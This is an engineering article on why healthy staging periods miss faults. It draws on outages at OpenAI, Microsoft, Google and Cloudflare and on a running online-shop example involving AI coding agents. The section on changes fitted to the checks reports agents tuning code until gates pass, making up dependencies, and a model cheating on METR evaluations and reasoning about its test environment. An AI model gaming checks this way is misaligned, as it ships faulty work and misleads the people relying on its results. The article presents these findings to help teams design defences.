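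Before the release, OpenAI checked how much processor time and memory the new service would need in each cluster, but not how much load it would put on the control plane's servers. Its rollout process also monitored the health of services more closely than the health of the clusters.

Caching then delayed the symptoms. Programs in these clusters found each other through DNS, a directory that depended on the control plane. Each node cached recent answers, so programs could still find each other for a while after the control plane failed. Over about 20 minutes the cached answers expired and services began to fail, but by then the rollout had continued to other clusters. The surge of new lookups added more load.

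Caching delayed the failure, so an hour's pause after the first large production cluster would probably have revealed it before it spread. Even a month in the small staging cluster would not have revealed it, because the load grew quadratically with cluster size. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause within minutes, but removing the new service required the control plane it had overloaded. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking some requests to the control plane and giving its servers more resources.

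### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some systems stay overloaded after the original disturbance has ended. Bronson, Aghayev, Charapko and Zhu named these *metastable failures* in a 2021 paper, *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a *sustaining effect*, usually a feedback loop, keeps it there.

Retries are a common sustaining effect. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 queries a second, customers generate 800, and the shop's software repeats any query that times out, up to twice. A ten-second network fault creates a backlog. Answers now arrive after the time limit, so the software discards them and repeats the queries. Each original query becomes three, so the database receives 2,400 a second and the backlog keeps growing even though the network has recovered. Engineers have to switch off the retries or cut customers' queries to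 below 333 a second, so that the database can keep up even when each query is sent three times.

Below 333 queries a second, this database recovers from a disturbance by itself. Between 333 and 1,000, it works normally until something disturbs it, a state Bronson and colleagues call vulnerable. They note that many production systems run in this state all the time because it uses the hardware more efficiently. Because the fault requires both high load and a disturbance, the database would pass a load test at 800 queries a second with no network interruption, and it would also pass a test that interrupted the network at staging's usual ten queries a second.

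An agent could easily make this worse with a change that looks like an improvement. Adding a third retry lowers the safe level from 333 queries a second to 250. The new code may never run in staging, where queries rarely time out.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. Retries helped to sustain more than half of them. Public reports overrepresent large outages at companies that publish them, so the study doesn't show how common these failures are in general.

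Traffic that moves away from failed servers can have the same effect. Imagine 100 servers, each of which locks up above 1,000 requests a second, and traffic that a load balancer spreads evenly across those still working:

| Situation | Total requests a second | Working servers | Requests a second per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 14 servers out | 80,000 | 86 | 930 |
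| 10% more traffic | 88,000 | 100 | 880 |
| Both together | 88,000 | 86 | 1,023 |
| One server has locked up | 88,000 | 85 | 1,035 |
| Twenty have locked up | 88,000 | 66 | 1,333 |

The system can lose 14 servers or take 10% more traffic without harm, but both together push every server over its limit. Each failure then increases the load on the rest, because the load balancer redirects the failed server's traffic to them. This is the intended behavior, and it normally keeps customers from noticing a broken server.

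Restarting the servers doesn't end the failure. If engineers bring back 20 at once and all the traffic is still waiting, each receives 4,400 requests a second and locks up again. To recover, engineers must bring back at least 88 servers at once or limit traffic to what the restarted servers can handle.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Lock contention and redistributed traffic combined on 12 and 13 November 2026, when most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. In July, Microsoft had begun releasing a fix for the many gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote in a summary of the outage that the fix went through the company's staged deployment process and reached servers worldwide over several weeks. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026)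 reports that it then ran everywhere for more than three months without visible harm.

The fix contained a latent fault. Under some kinds of heavy load, work inside a Windows process that handled incoming connections piled up behind a lock until the server ran out of processor time and memory. Microsoft had load-tested its gateways, but with different traffic and mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

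The trouble began at 01:07 UTC on 12 November with a routing problem in the eastern United States. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, this caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, and an automatic system moved Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Such moves are routine, but Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, citing Microsoft's preliminary findings, reports that this one increased the gateway's load and changed its mix of traffic, and that isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service.

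About fifteen hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Servers locked up, traffic management sent their users to other servers, and those locked up too. Microsoft says the outage began at 16:20 UTC. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers between the gateway's thousands of capacity units, and between regions, were meant to contain the failure but did not. Lamanna attributed this to a separate issue that he did not explain, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

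Accounts of the missing 14% differ because Microsoft revised its explanation. Its preliminary report of 15 November blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day. Its final report on incident MO1550821, *Post Incident Report* (2026), gives planned maintenance as the reason, and IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service at the time. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) confirms that the final report replaces the preliminary one, so planned maintenance is the explanation to use. It is also more useful to testers, because every deployment that takes servers out of service recreates the condition.

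The 80% figure also needs correcting. Lamanna's summary gave it for the gateway's servers without naming a region, so many news reports applied it to the whole world. El Cronista (2026), describing the final report, limits it to servers in North America. The narrower scope is better, although it depends on one newspaper's account. The effects were global in either case.

### Why undoing the change took so long

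Each remaining server was receiving far more traffic than usual, which looked like a surge in demand. Engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that customers were not sending more traffic and that the extra load had shifted from the servers that had disappeared. By 22:00, restarts and attempts to bypass parts of the system had failed. Two and a half hours later, engineers found that competing processes were blocking connections. They began to reverse the July change at 07:20 the next morning, fifteen hours after the outage started.

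Microsoft's tools for reversing changes quickly include rollback, *flighting* (releasing a change to successive groups of users), and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off). Lamanna wrote that none of these could quickly remove a defect that was several months old. He did not explain why, but one likely difficulty is that the previous version already contained the defect, while a version from before July would have lacked months of other changes. Engineers instead built an update that restored the affected code to its earlier state.

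Installing the update was also slow. According to El Cronista, engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. Waiting traffic had been overwhelming servers as soon as they came back, as in the invented cluster. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a widespread failure, so engineers updated large groups of servers at a time, in some cases more than half a region, and restored traffic gradually.

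Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to Microsoft's other gateway and recovered sooner. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons". Microsoft recorded that the active impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November.

Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. This is the company's own finding, but the published sequence of events can be explained without AI. The case therefore shows a limit of gates that applies whether a person or an AI writes the change.

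That limit is severe. The July fix ran in production for three months, the length of about 270 consecutive eight-hour healthy periods, with real customers and far more traffic than any staging environment would have had. Even production had stayed below the threshold. In its final report, Microsoft adds that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the North American peak were together within normal operating limits, and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The invented cluster shows how a defect can stay hidden for months and then cause disruption under normal conditions. If its servers could take 1,500 requests a second before a bad change and 1,000 after it, they could have handled the conditions that produce 1,023 only before the change, and on an ordinary day at 800 nobody would have seen any difference.

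Microsoft's planned repairs mostly limit how far such a failure can spread. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, divided gateway capacity and a different response when Teams traffic fails. These changes would help even if testing missed the defect.

### Loading the service until it fails

A load test that stops at the expected peak can miss this kind of fault. In the invented cluster, 880 requests a second per server is a realistic busy day, and the defective version passes at that level. The team should instead allow for extra traffic and missing servers together:

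load per server = normal peak × (1 + extra traffic) / (1 − share of servers missing)

If the normal peak is 800, traffic is 10% above that peak and 14% of servers are missing, this gives 1,023. To also survive traffic 20% above the normal peak with a quarter of the servers gone, the team has to test at 1,280.

An even better test keeps raising the load until the service fails, and does the same with the version now in production. If the old version fails at 1,500 requests a second and the new one at 1,000, the change has removed a third of the capacity. The gate can block the change on that comparison alone, without anyone predicting which combination of events will use up the spare capacity. Each server has its own limit, so the test needs only one server and software that can send it perhaps 2,000 requests a second. The test will miss limits that servers share, such as the number of connections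 a database accepts, unless the team scales those limits down as the shop did in its staging environment.

This test has to run before the healthy period or in a separate environment, because it deliberately makes the service fail. In staging, the failure would end the healthy period and count against a good version.

The software that generates the load can also hide the fault. Many tools simulate a fixed number of customers, each of whom waits for a reply before sending the next request. A hundred of them send 1,000 requests a second if replies take a tenth of a second, but only 100 if the service slows down and replies take a second. This drop in load keeps the queue from building up. To imitate public traffic, the tool has to keep sending requests on schedule whether or not earlier ones have finished.

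### Using production's hardware and traffic

Software that passes tests on a machine with few cores may still fail on one with many, because contention can grow with the number of cores. The team should therefore test on every type of machine that production uses, or at least on the one with the most cores. In the cloud, this may only require renting one large machine for an hour or two, but a company that owns its hardware may have to take a machine out of production or buy a spare. The test also needs enough load to cause contention, since a lock that threads don't compete for works equally well on any number of cores.

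Realistic traffic is harder to obtain. A team can record production requests and replay them later, or copy live requests to staging and discard its responses. Both methods can reveal faults that depend on a mix of requests nobody thought to test. The replayed or copied requests can also charge real cards and send real parcels, so staging needs the test keys and simulated suppliers described earlier. Recorded requests contain customers' details, which the team has to mask as it would in any other copied data. Staging's data also has to match production's data at the time of recording. If a customer ordered the last blue shirt on Tuesday, replaying the order against a database that has none in stock tests only the error message.

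Raising the volume of replayed traffic distorts it further. If the team doubles the load by replaying the same hour of product searches twice at once, the second replay requests products that the first has just cached. The database does little extra work, so the service seems to have more capacity than it does. Replaying two different hours together avoids most of this. Copied live traffic arrives at the right times, but a staging environment with two instances of a service can accept only a small part of the traffic that thirty instances receive in production.

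Recordings also leave out how customers and other programs would react to the version under test. The recorded requests came from people whose pages loaded quickly. If the new version is slow, customers would reload the page and calling software would retry, but a replay sends only the original requests. To find overload that sustains itself through retries, the team also has to run the calling software with its actual timeouts.

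For a service that runs a large language model, the number of requests is a particularly poor measure of the workload, because answering a question in one word takes far less computation than writing a ten-page summary of a long document. A useful recording keeps the arrival times and the lengths of both the input and the output. Many such services also save work when several requests begin with the same text, such as a common set of instructions. If the team protects privacy by replacing every prompt with random words of the same length, the shared openings disappear and the test leaves out those savings. Replacing each repeated passage with the same invented passage preserves the sharing but takes more careful preparation. A new version of the model may still give longer or shorter answers, so the recorded output lengths may no longer apply.

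A recording contains only events that have already happened, so a replay of a whole ordinary week of Exchange Online traffic could have missed Teams traffic on the same gateway. But moving Teams between gateways was a known and routine response, so testers could have recorded both kinds of traffic and combined them. Whether that would have exposed the July defect depends on traffic details that Microsoft has not published.

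### Removing servers during the test

The cascade in the invented example can also occur in a much smaller cluster. If seven servers share 6,160 requests a second, each carries 880, the same as a server in the full cluster on a busy day. Switching one off removes about 14% of the capacity and raises the load on each of the other six to 1,027 requests a second. When one of those locks up, the remaining five receive 1,232 each and soon lock up too. An hour-long test on this cluster uses seven server-hours, while the full cluster uses 2,400 in a day. The test reveals both the defect and how the load balancer spreads it.

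After the failure, the team should return traffic to normal, put the missing server back and check whether the service recovers without help. If it stays down, the team has found a metastable failure and can practise ending it in staging, for example by restricting traffic while servers restart. The team can also interrupt the network for ten seconds at full load, which would expose the fault in the database with too many retries.

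A cluster of seven servers can't show whether failures stay within one region. To test this, staging needs at least two separate groups of servers, with the same barriers and traffic management as production. Testing the barrier that failed at Microsoft would have required this setup, though two groups may not reproduce every fault that a company with thousands of capacity units encounters. Some companies instead remove servers from production during quiet hours. This gives the most realistic result but puts real customers at risk, and the test is weaker because the remaining servers have spare capacity at those hours.

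### Estimating from several cluster sizes

Teams can't usually afford a second cluster of 5,000 nodes for each change, but they can run the change in clusters of 25, 50 and 100 nodes and measure how the work grows. If the work doubles each time the number of nodes doubles, it grows in proportion to the number of nodes. If it quadruples, it grows with the square of that number, as in the simplified OpenAI example.

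The team has to subtract what the control plane was doing already. Suppose that was 10,000 units at every size:

| Nodes | Load without the change | Load with the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10,000 | 10,625 | 625 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Going from 25 nodes to 50 raises the total by only 18%, but the difference quadruples. If it keeps quadrupling each time the node count doubles, it reaches 25 million units at 5,000 nodes.

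Such an estimate can be rough and still be good enough. If measurement errors made the difference grow by a factor of 3.6 or 4.4 per doubling, the estimate for 5,000 nodes would be about 14 million or 43 million, and a control plane that can handle one million would still fail. When the estimate is close to the capacity, the team needs a larger test cluster. For this, Kubernetes developers use imitation nodes, which contact the control plane like real ones but run no real programs, so one machine can simulate many nodes.

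Extrapolation works only for growth that has already begun at the sizes tested. It will miss a table that overflows at 4,096 nodes or a lock that becomes busy only at 3,000. It also requires measuring the right component. OpenAI could have tested its new service at three cluster sizes and still missed the fault if it had recorded only the service's own CPU and memory use.

The estimate from several sizes is worth running for any change that puts new software on every machine, and the single-server test is worth running for any change to locks, pools, time limits or retries. Both can finish in an hour or two, so even a team with many agent changes could run them once per batch. Tests with replayed traffic and separate groups of servers take much more upkeep. They make most sense for components like Microsoft's gateway, where one failure can stop a service that has no other route for its traffic.

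## Other faults that a healthy staging period can miss

Heavy traffic cannot expose a fault in code that no request reaches. In June 2025, a defect in Google Cloud stayed hidden for two weeks under full production traffic because the faulty code would not run until someone changed a piece of data.

### Code that never runs

Service Control is the Google Cloud program that checks whether each request has permission and stays within the customer's quota, or usage limit. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full. According to the report, Google added a feature for extra quota checks on 29 May and released it region by region. The new code would run only after somebody added a quota policy that used it, and nobody did during the rollout. Every region had the new version but never ran the new code, so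 the monitoring had nothing to detect.

On 12 June, a policy change arrived with some fields blank by mistake. Google (2025) called it an invalid automated quota update in an earlier, shorter notice. Google's databases copied the change around the world within seconds. In every region, the new code tried to read a missing value, had no error handling for that case, and crashed again each time it restarted. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but the off switch they had prepared took 40 minutes to reach every region. The largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting copies of the code overloaded the database they shared.

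Those two weeks equal 42 eight-hour healthy periods. Staging might still have missed the fault if a feature flag had turned the new code on gradually, starting with internal projects, although Google writes that staging would have caught it. A flag would have made engineers run the new code in staging deliberately, but the crash also required a blank field, so a test with complete policies might have passed.

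A second Google outage shows why a separate switch isn't enough. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change turned on a code path in the safety filter that serves all Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that certain requests then disrupted the filter, causing errors for almost two hours. Testers would have needed to send those requests to find the fault.

A changed line that did not run during the healthy period may contain a fault that staging missed. To find such lines, the pipeline can compare the change with a coverage record, which shows which lines ran. Suppose an agent adds refunds to gift cards at the online shop, and 31 of its 40 changed lines run in staging. The other nine all handle expired cards. The gate can block the change until a test order uses an expired card or a person accepts that those lines have not run. Recording coverage slows a program down, so the shop might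 do it on only one of its two staging copies.

Coverage alone can miss faults like the one in Google's outage, because a line of code can run a million times with complete data and still crash on the first blank field. The test requests therefore need to include some missing, empty and oversized values for each field the changed code reads.

The team can then put the new code behind a switch that is off by default, as Google has promised to do for all its critical programs. The first healthy period checks that the version works with the switch off. Turning the switch on is a separate change that also goes through staging. Each feature therefore needs two healthy periods, and old switches accumulate. Ten switches have 1,024 possible combinations, so the team should remove each one once its feature is permanently on.

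### Data and settings that bypass the gate

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters gives each request a bot score, an estimate of whether a program sent it. The filter reads a file of *features*, the traits its machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare sends a new copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes.

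On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produces the file. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the query behind the file didn't specify which database to read from, so under the new permissions it also returned duplicate rows from a second set of tables. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates raised the count above the 200 for which the traffic-handling software had reserved memory. The software crashed around the world, and restoring most traffic took about three hours.

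The engineers had been releasing the permission change gradually, to one part of the database at a time. This didn't contain the fault, because any updated part could generate a bad file, which then spread across the network. It also made diagnosis harder, because good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

A health gate on the traffic-handling software could not have stopped this, because nobody had changed that software. A healthy period tests code together with the configuration and data it reads. If someone replaces the data afterwards, production runs a combination that was never tested in staging. Data and configuration therefore need the same gate as code.

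Cloudflare already released software to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically reversed a release if something went wrong. Its configuration changes skipped these steps and reached most servers within seconds. *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published a month later, concedes that this speed is rarely necessary. Under the plan, each team defines the measurements, release steps and response to failure for its configuration as it does for its code.

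In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. A new tool called Snapstone packages a setting or data file and releases it gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. Previously, each team had to arrange this for itself, and not all did. The new process covers most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes. If a service can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem.

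Some data must reach production in less than eight hours. If the shop produces a new price list every hour, it needs a shorter gate made mostly of direct checks. Software can confirm that the list has no duplicate products or blank prices and that its length is within, say, 10% of the previous list's. One staging copy then loads the list and serves test orders for five minutes before the first production copy receives it. A length check like this would have blocked Cloudflare's file in seconds.

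A team can find data that bypasses its gate by listing everything a service reads while it runs and noting who can change each item without using the pipeline. It can also check whether any item has changed since the last healthy period by comparing the item's digest in production with the one recorded then.

Seemingly harmless switches can also trigger faults that a healthy staging period misses. On 5 December 2025, before the plan was complete, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a larger memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool, which had no effect on customers' traffic, couldn't handle the new limit, so engineers turned it off through the system that changes settings everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare had never used its emergency off switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for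 many years (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. An agent could easily label such a change low-risk. The team should try every off switch in staging, on each type of rule or feature it might have to disable.

### Wrong answers without errors

In November, Cloudflare's older traffic software gave every request a bot score of zero without crashing or reporting errors. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away real visitors, but a gate based on error rates would have passed the change.

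The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose the shop gives members 10% off and is also holding a 20%-off sale. The current code applies one discount after the other, so a £50 order costs a member £50 × 0.9 × 0.8 = £36. An agent speeds up the calculation by adding the discounts together first. The order now costs £50 × 0.7 = £35.

| Measurement | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 0.02% | 0.02% |
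| 99th-percentile response time | 80 ms | 50 ms |
| Test order for one shirt, no discount | Correct | Correct |
| £50 order with both discounts | £36 | £35 |

The gate monitors the first three rows, and the new version looks better on them than the old one. Average revenue per order wouldn't reveal the fault either. If 4% of orders use both discounts, the average falls by only about 0.1%, far less than it varies from day to day. At 20,000 orders a day of £50 each, the shop would lose £800 a day.

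Comparing the old and new versions' outputs would catch this. The pipeline sends each test order to both versions with the same product data and date, compares the totals, and stops the change if any order's totals differ. If the test orders have the same mix of discounts as real ones, 100 orders have a 98% chance of including at least one with both discounts.

The comparison has to ignore fields that should differ, such as order numbers. Each version also needs its own copy of the data, because otherwise one version could sell the last shirt and the other would then find it out of stock when processing the same order. If a change is supposed to alter prices, someone writes down in advance which orders should change and by how much, and the change fails the gate if anything else differs.

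Two versions can also produce the same wrong answer, which is likely if the fault predates the change. To catch such faults, the shop needs rules that don't depend on either version. For example, an order's total must equal its items minus discounts plus tax, and a refund can't exceed the payment. The test orders with known totals should also include some with several discounts.

Tests often don't check a change's numerical results or whether it saves the resources it was meant to save. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied 36 large changes to three widely used programs for training and running AI models. For 24 of them, none of the developers' own tests checked a numerical result. Fifteen of the changes were meant to save time, memory or communication between machines, and for 13 of these no test checked the saving.

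The researchers had six AI models write their own versions of the 36 changes and ran extra tests that the models had not seen. Of the submissions that passed every official test, 32% failed the extra ones. The sample is small, and the researchers chose large, difficult changes, so the rate for everyday work is probably different.

### Changes that are harmful only together

Two changes that each work alone can also produce a wrong price when combined. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that would suit the shop. One agent adds a cache that keeps prices in memory, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache whenever it changes that price. A second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database, without clearing the cache. A bulk update then lowers a price from 100 to 80 in the database,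 but customers still see 100.

The merge tool reports no conflict because the two agents edited different lines, and each change would pass if staged separately.

The risk grows faster than the number of agents. If each agent has one change in progress, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 pairs of changes that could interfere. The following table assumes, for illustration, that one pair in 1,000 is harmful and that pairs are independent.

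| Changes in progress | Pairs | Chance of at least one harmful pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% |
| 60 | 1,770 | 83% |

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project. The share rose from about 53% in projects with fewer than six agent pull requests to about 90% in the busiest. They also tried merging a sample of overlapping pairs. The text conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same type of agent and in 41.7% of pairs from different types. These conflicts are relatively safe because the merge stops and someone has to resolve them, so the harmful pairs are among those that merge cleanly.

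Nobody has a good estimate of how common harmful pairs are. Xia and colleagues had AI models redo 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a web framework, and only one of 834 runs showed interference. The changes in each pair edited at least one file in common, which should make interference more likely than in random pairs. But people had already reviewed and merged the original changes, and may have made them compatible. When the researchers instead built tasks in which one change altered something the other relied on, 97% of runs failed after merging. This result shows that such interference can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

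A healthy period can miss faults that appear only when a version runs with changes that reached production after the period began. Suppose change A enters production at noon, while change B is halfway through its eight hours in staging. B finishes at four o'clock without having run with A. The pipeline can record which production version each change ran with and, if that version is no longer current when the change reaches the gate, require a short run of the combination.

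If changes A and B fail when combined, the team should run the same full set of checks on A alone, on B alone and on both. Xia and colleagues first tested each change only with its own tests, which made many ordinary faults look like interactions. If one change broke the other change's tests by itself, it seemed to break them only after the merge.

Agents can avoid some of these failures if they know about each other's work. In the constructed tasks, a short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. Those messages accurately described finished changes, but agents working in parallel would often have only a plan or a half-finished draft to share. Smaller changes may help too, since *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that text conflicts become more likely as agents' pull requests get larger.

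### Changes fitted to the checks

The faults above get past the gate by accident. An agent that keeps revising a change until it passes makes this more likely.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a limit of 100 connections per copy, and test orders fail because staging's scaled-down database accepts only 133 connections from two copies. The agent tries 90, 80 and 70, which also fail, then 66, which passes because two copies can open at most 132. In production, thirty copies could open 1,980 of the 2,000 available connections, leaving 20 for the nightly stock count, the reporting tools and any engineer logging in during an emergency. Because the agent lowered the limit only until the failures stopped, it settled on about the highest value the gate would accept, which is rarely the safest one.

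An agent that can retry is also more likely to get a bad change through by luck. If each bad change has a 5% chance of passing, 20 independent tries give a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance that at least one passes. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent learns from each failure. What it learns can lead it to a proper repair, or to a version that avoids only the failures the gate can detect.

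A long series of failures is also a reason to doubt the version that finally passes. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at an easy task are sound, but only one in a hundred at a hard task. Sound versions always pass, and bad ones pass 5% of the time. About 5% of the versions that pass are then bad on the easy task, compared with about 83% on the hard one. The chance of eight failures in a row is about 0.3% on the easy task and 61% on the hard one, so if the ninth version passes, it probably came from the hard task.

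*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then runs hidden tests that use the features together. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew as tasks became more complex. The gap doesn't measure cheating precisely because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may simply contain a mistake. The distinction matters little for a health gate, since customers get a faulty version either way.

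*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software and sometimes replaced a missing component with something they had made up. Instructing them not to do this reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it.

Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited, and detected it more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts scored as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them scored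 as successes. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

A team that sees only "passed" is using the same scoring method that produced the 270 hours. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A staging result is weaker evidence if the system can tell a test from production, because the system may behave differently after release.

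Hidden checks are the most direct countermeasure. The separation of permissions already keeps the agent from editing the gate, but the team also has to keep it from reading some of the checks. The requirements should stay visible. When Deng and colleagues gave models only the original descriptions of the 36 changes, no model completed any task, partly because the descriptions left out details that the tests relied on. The researchers therefore stated every requirement and hid only the tests. They kept a hidden test only if it accepted the developers' own solution in repeated runs and rejected several deliberately wrong ones. The shop could check its hidden test orders in the same way.

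A limit on retries works well alongside hidden checks. Suppose the hidden checks catch four out of five bad versions that would otherwise pass, so a bad version's chance of passing falls from 5% to 1% per try:

| Checks | Chance that a bad version passes within 3 tries | Within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 14% | 64% |
| Visible and hidden | 3% | 18% |

These figures apply only if the agent learns nothing from the hidden checks. If a hidden check gives it a detailed error message, it can fit the next version to that check as well. The agent should therefore learn only that the version failed, while a person sees the details. The team should also replace hidden checks from time to time. The limit has to apply to the task, including attempts by other agents. Otherwise an agent could get a fresh allowance by resubmitting the same change under a new name.

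After the third failure, the task goes to a person, who reads the failed attempts in order, looking for the cause of each failure and checking whether the next version addressed it. In the connection example, the series 100, 90, 80, 70, 66 shows that the agent was searching for the gate's limit, while 66 alone would look like a considered choice. The series might also lead the reviewer to ask why orders hold their connections for so long, since shortening that time could remove the waits without raising the connection limit.

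## Releasing to production in steps, undoing changes and measuring what escaped

Hidden checks and retry limits reduce the number of faulty versions that pass the gate, but some will still pass. The number of customers they harm depends on how the team releases them, and the harm lasts longer if the team can't undo the release.

Production has conditions that staging lacks, including real customers' mix of requests, years of untidy data, every copy of every service, and suppliers that sometimes reply slowly. A canary release tests a change under many of these conditions while putting few customers at risk.

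### What a small share of traffic can show

The online shop takes 20,000 orders a day, or about 14 a minute. Suppose a new version breaks every order and an alarm stops it after five minutes. About 70 orders fail if all thirty copies of the order service run that version, but only two or three fail if one copy runs it. The alarm has to be based on that copy's own signals, as Amazon's is, because one bad copy in thirty may barely change the total across all copies.

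A canary is much worse at catching rare faults. One copy handles about 28 orders an hour, so by the 3/n rule, a clean hour rules out only faults that break more than about 11% of orders. To rule out a fault that breaks one order in 1,000, the team needs 3,000 orders, which take four and a half days to reach a single copy. Staging handles that many in five hours at ten test orders a minute. For product search, production is faster. A canary that receives one-thirtieth of 5,000 searches a second serves three million in five hours, while staging needs 35 days at one a second.

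Checking the canary repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If the team runs a statistical test on the accumulated data ten times, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version has roughly a 19% chance of failing at least once. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore calls for statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed limits set beforehand.

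A canary at normal load can also miss a fault that appears only above a certain load. The team can look for such a fault by sending one production server more than its share of traffic. In the invented cluster described earlier, 100 servers each handle 800 requests a second, and the defective version locks up above 1,000. If engineers raise one server to 1,100, it locks up and its current requests fail, but the other 99 then carry only about 808 each. This test uses real hardware and traffic, and takes one server out of service for a few minutes. It will not find limits that servers share, such as the number of connections a database accepts.

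### Amazon's sequence

Amazon releases to production in stages mainly to prevent a bad change from harming several regions at once, or several *availability zones* in one region. A zone is a group of data centres that should keep working if another zone fails. When Liguori described the process, Amazon had 24 regions and 76 zones. Releasing to them one at a time would have been safest but could have taken weeks, so Amazon releases to groups of increasing size. The table shows her sample pipeline.

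| Step | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start of every group | One machine, typically serving at most 10% of requests in its region or zone | 1 hour |
| First group | A region with few requests, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second group | A region with many requests, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Third group | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Fourth group | Up to twelve regions | 2 to 4 hours |
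| Fifth group | The remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Amazon makes the first full regional release in the quiet region to limit the harm. The release to the busy region then provides evidence about whether the new code works, because customers there are very likely to use all of it. Even in the later groups, Amazon changes only one zone in each region at a time.

After releasing to a single machine, most Amazon teams replace at most a third of a region's machines at once. The remaining machines can carry the load because every service has enough machines to handle the loss of a zone. Some teams replace only 5% at a time but roll back 33% at a time, so undoing a release is faster than making it.

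The listed waits add up to little more than a day. With extra waits inside each group and limits on when releases may start, a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Large or critical services take longer. A new change can enter the first step of the first group as soon as the previous one reaches the second step, so several changes can be rolling out at once.

These figures are from 2020, and AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) announced Liguori's description on 18 June. In later guidance, AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* still recommends starting with one machine and moving to larger groups, and AWS's *implement change* still warns against changing several zones in a region together. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends canaries and automatic rollback for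 releasing AI agents themselves. Neither that page nor AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* specifies how long to wait, so a team that adopts the 12-hour wait is following a default from 2020.

Shorter waits for later groups make sense if each region is a separate trial, but less so for something all regions share. If every region writes to one central database, that database receives its full load only after the last group. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. With the new connection limit on one, three, ten and then all thirty copies, the possible total rises from 680 to 840, 1,400 and 3,000 connections, and only the last step exceeds the database's limit of 2,000. Before each step, the team should calculate how much load the next one could put on shared resources. It should schedule the last step just before a daily peak, while engineers are at work.

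### Whether staging is worth its cost

Some engineers argue that a team with good canary releases should spend little on staging. Graphite, which makes code-review software, has published an undated account by an engineer who has worked with both approaches. At his previous employer, Airbnb, many services shared a staging environment that had no steady human traffic. The company tried generating data and copying production traffic, but the results were disappointing. It relied more on gradual production releases, in which software compared error rates and sent traffic back to the old version if they rose. Most services adopted this, and he reports a major fall in incidents but gives no figures.

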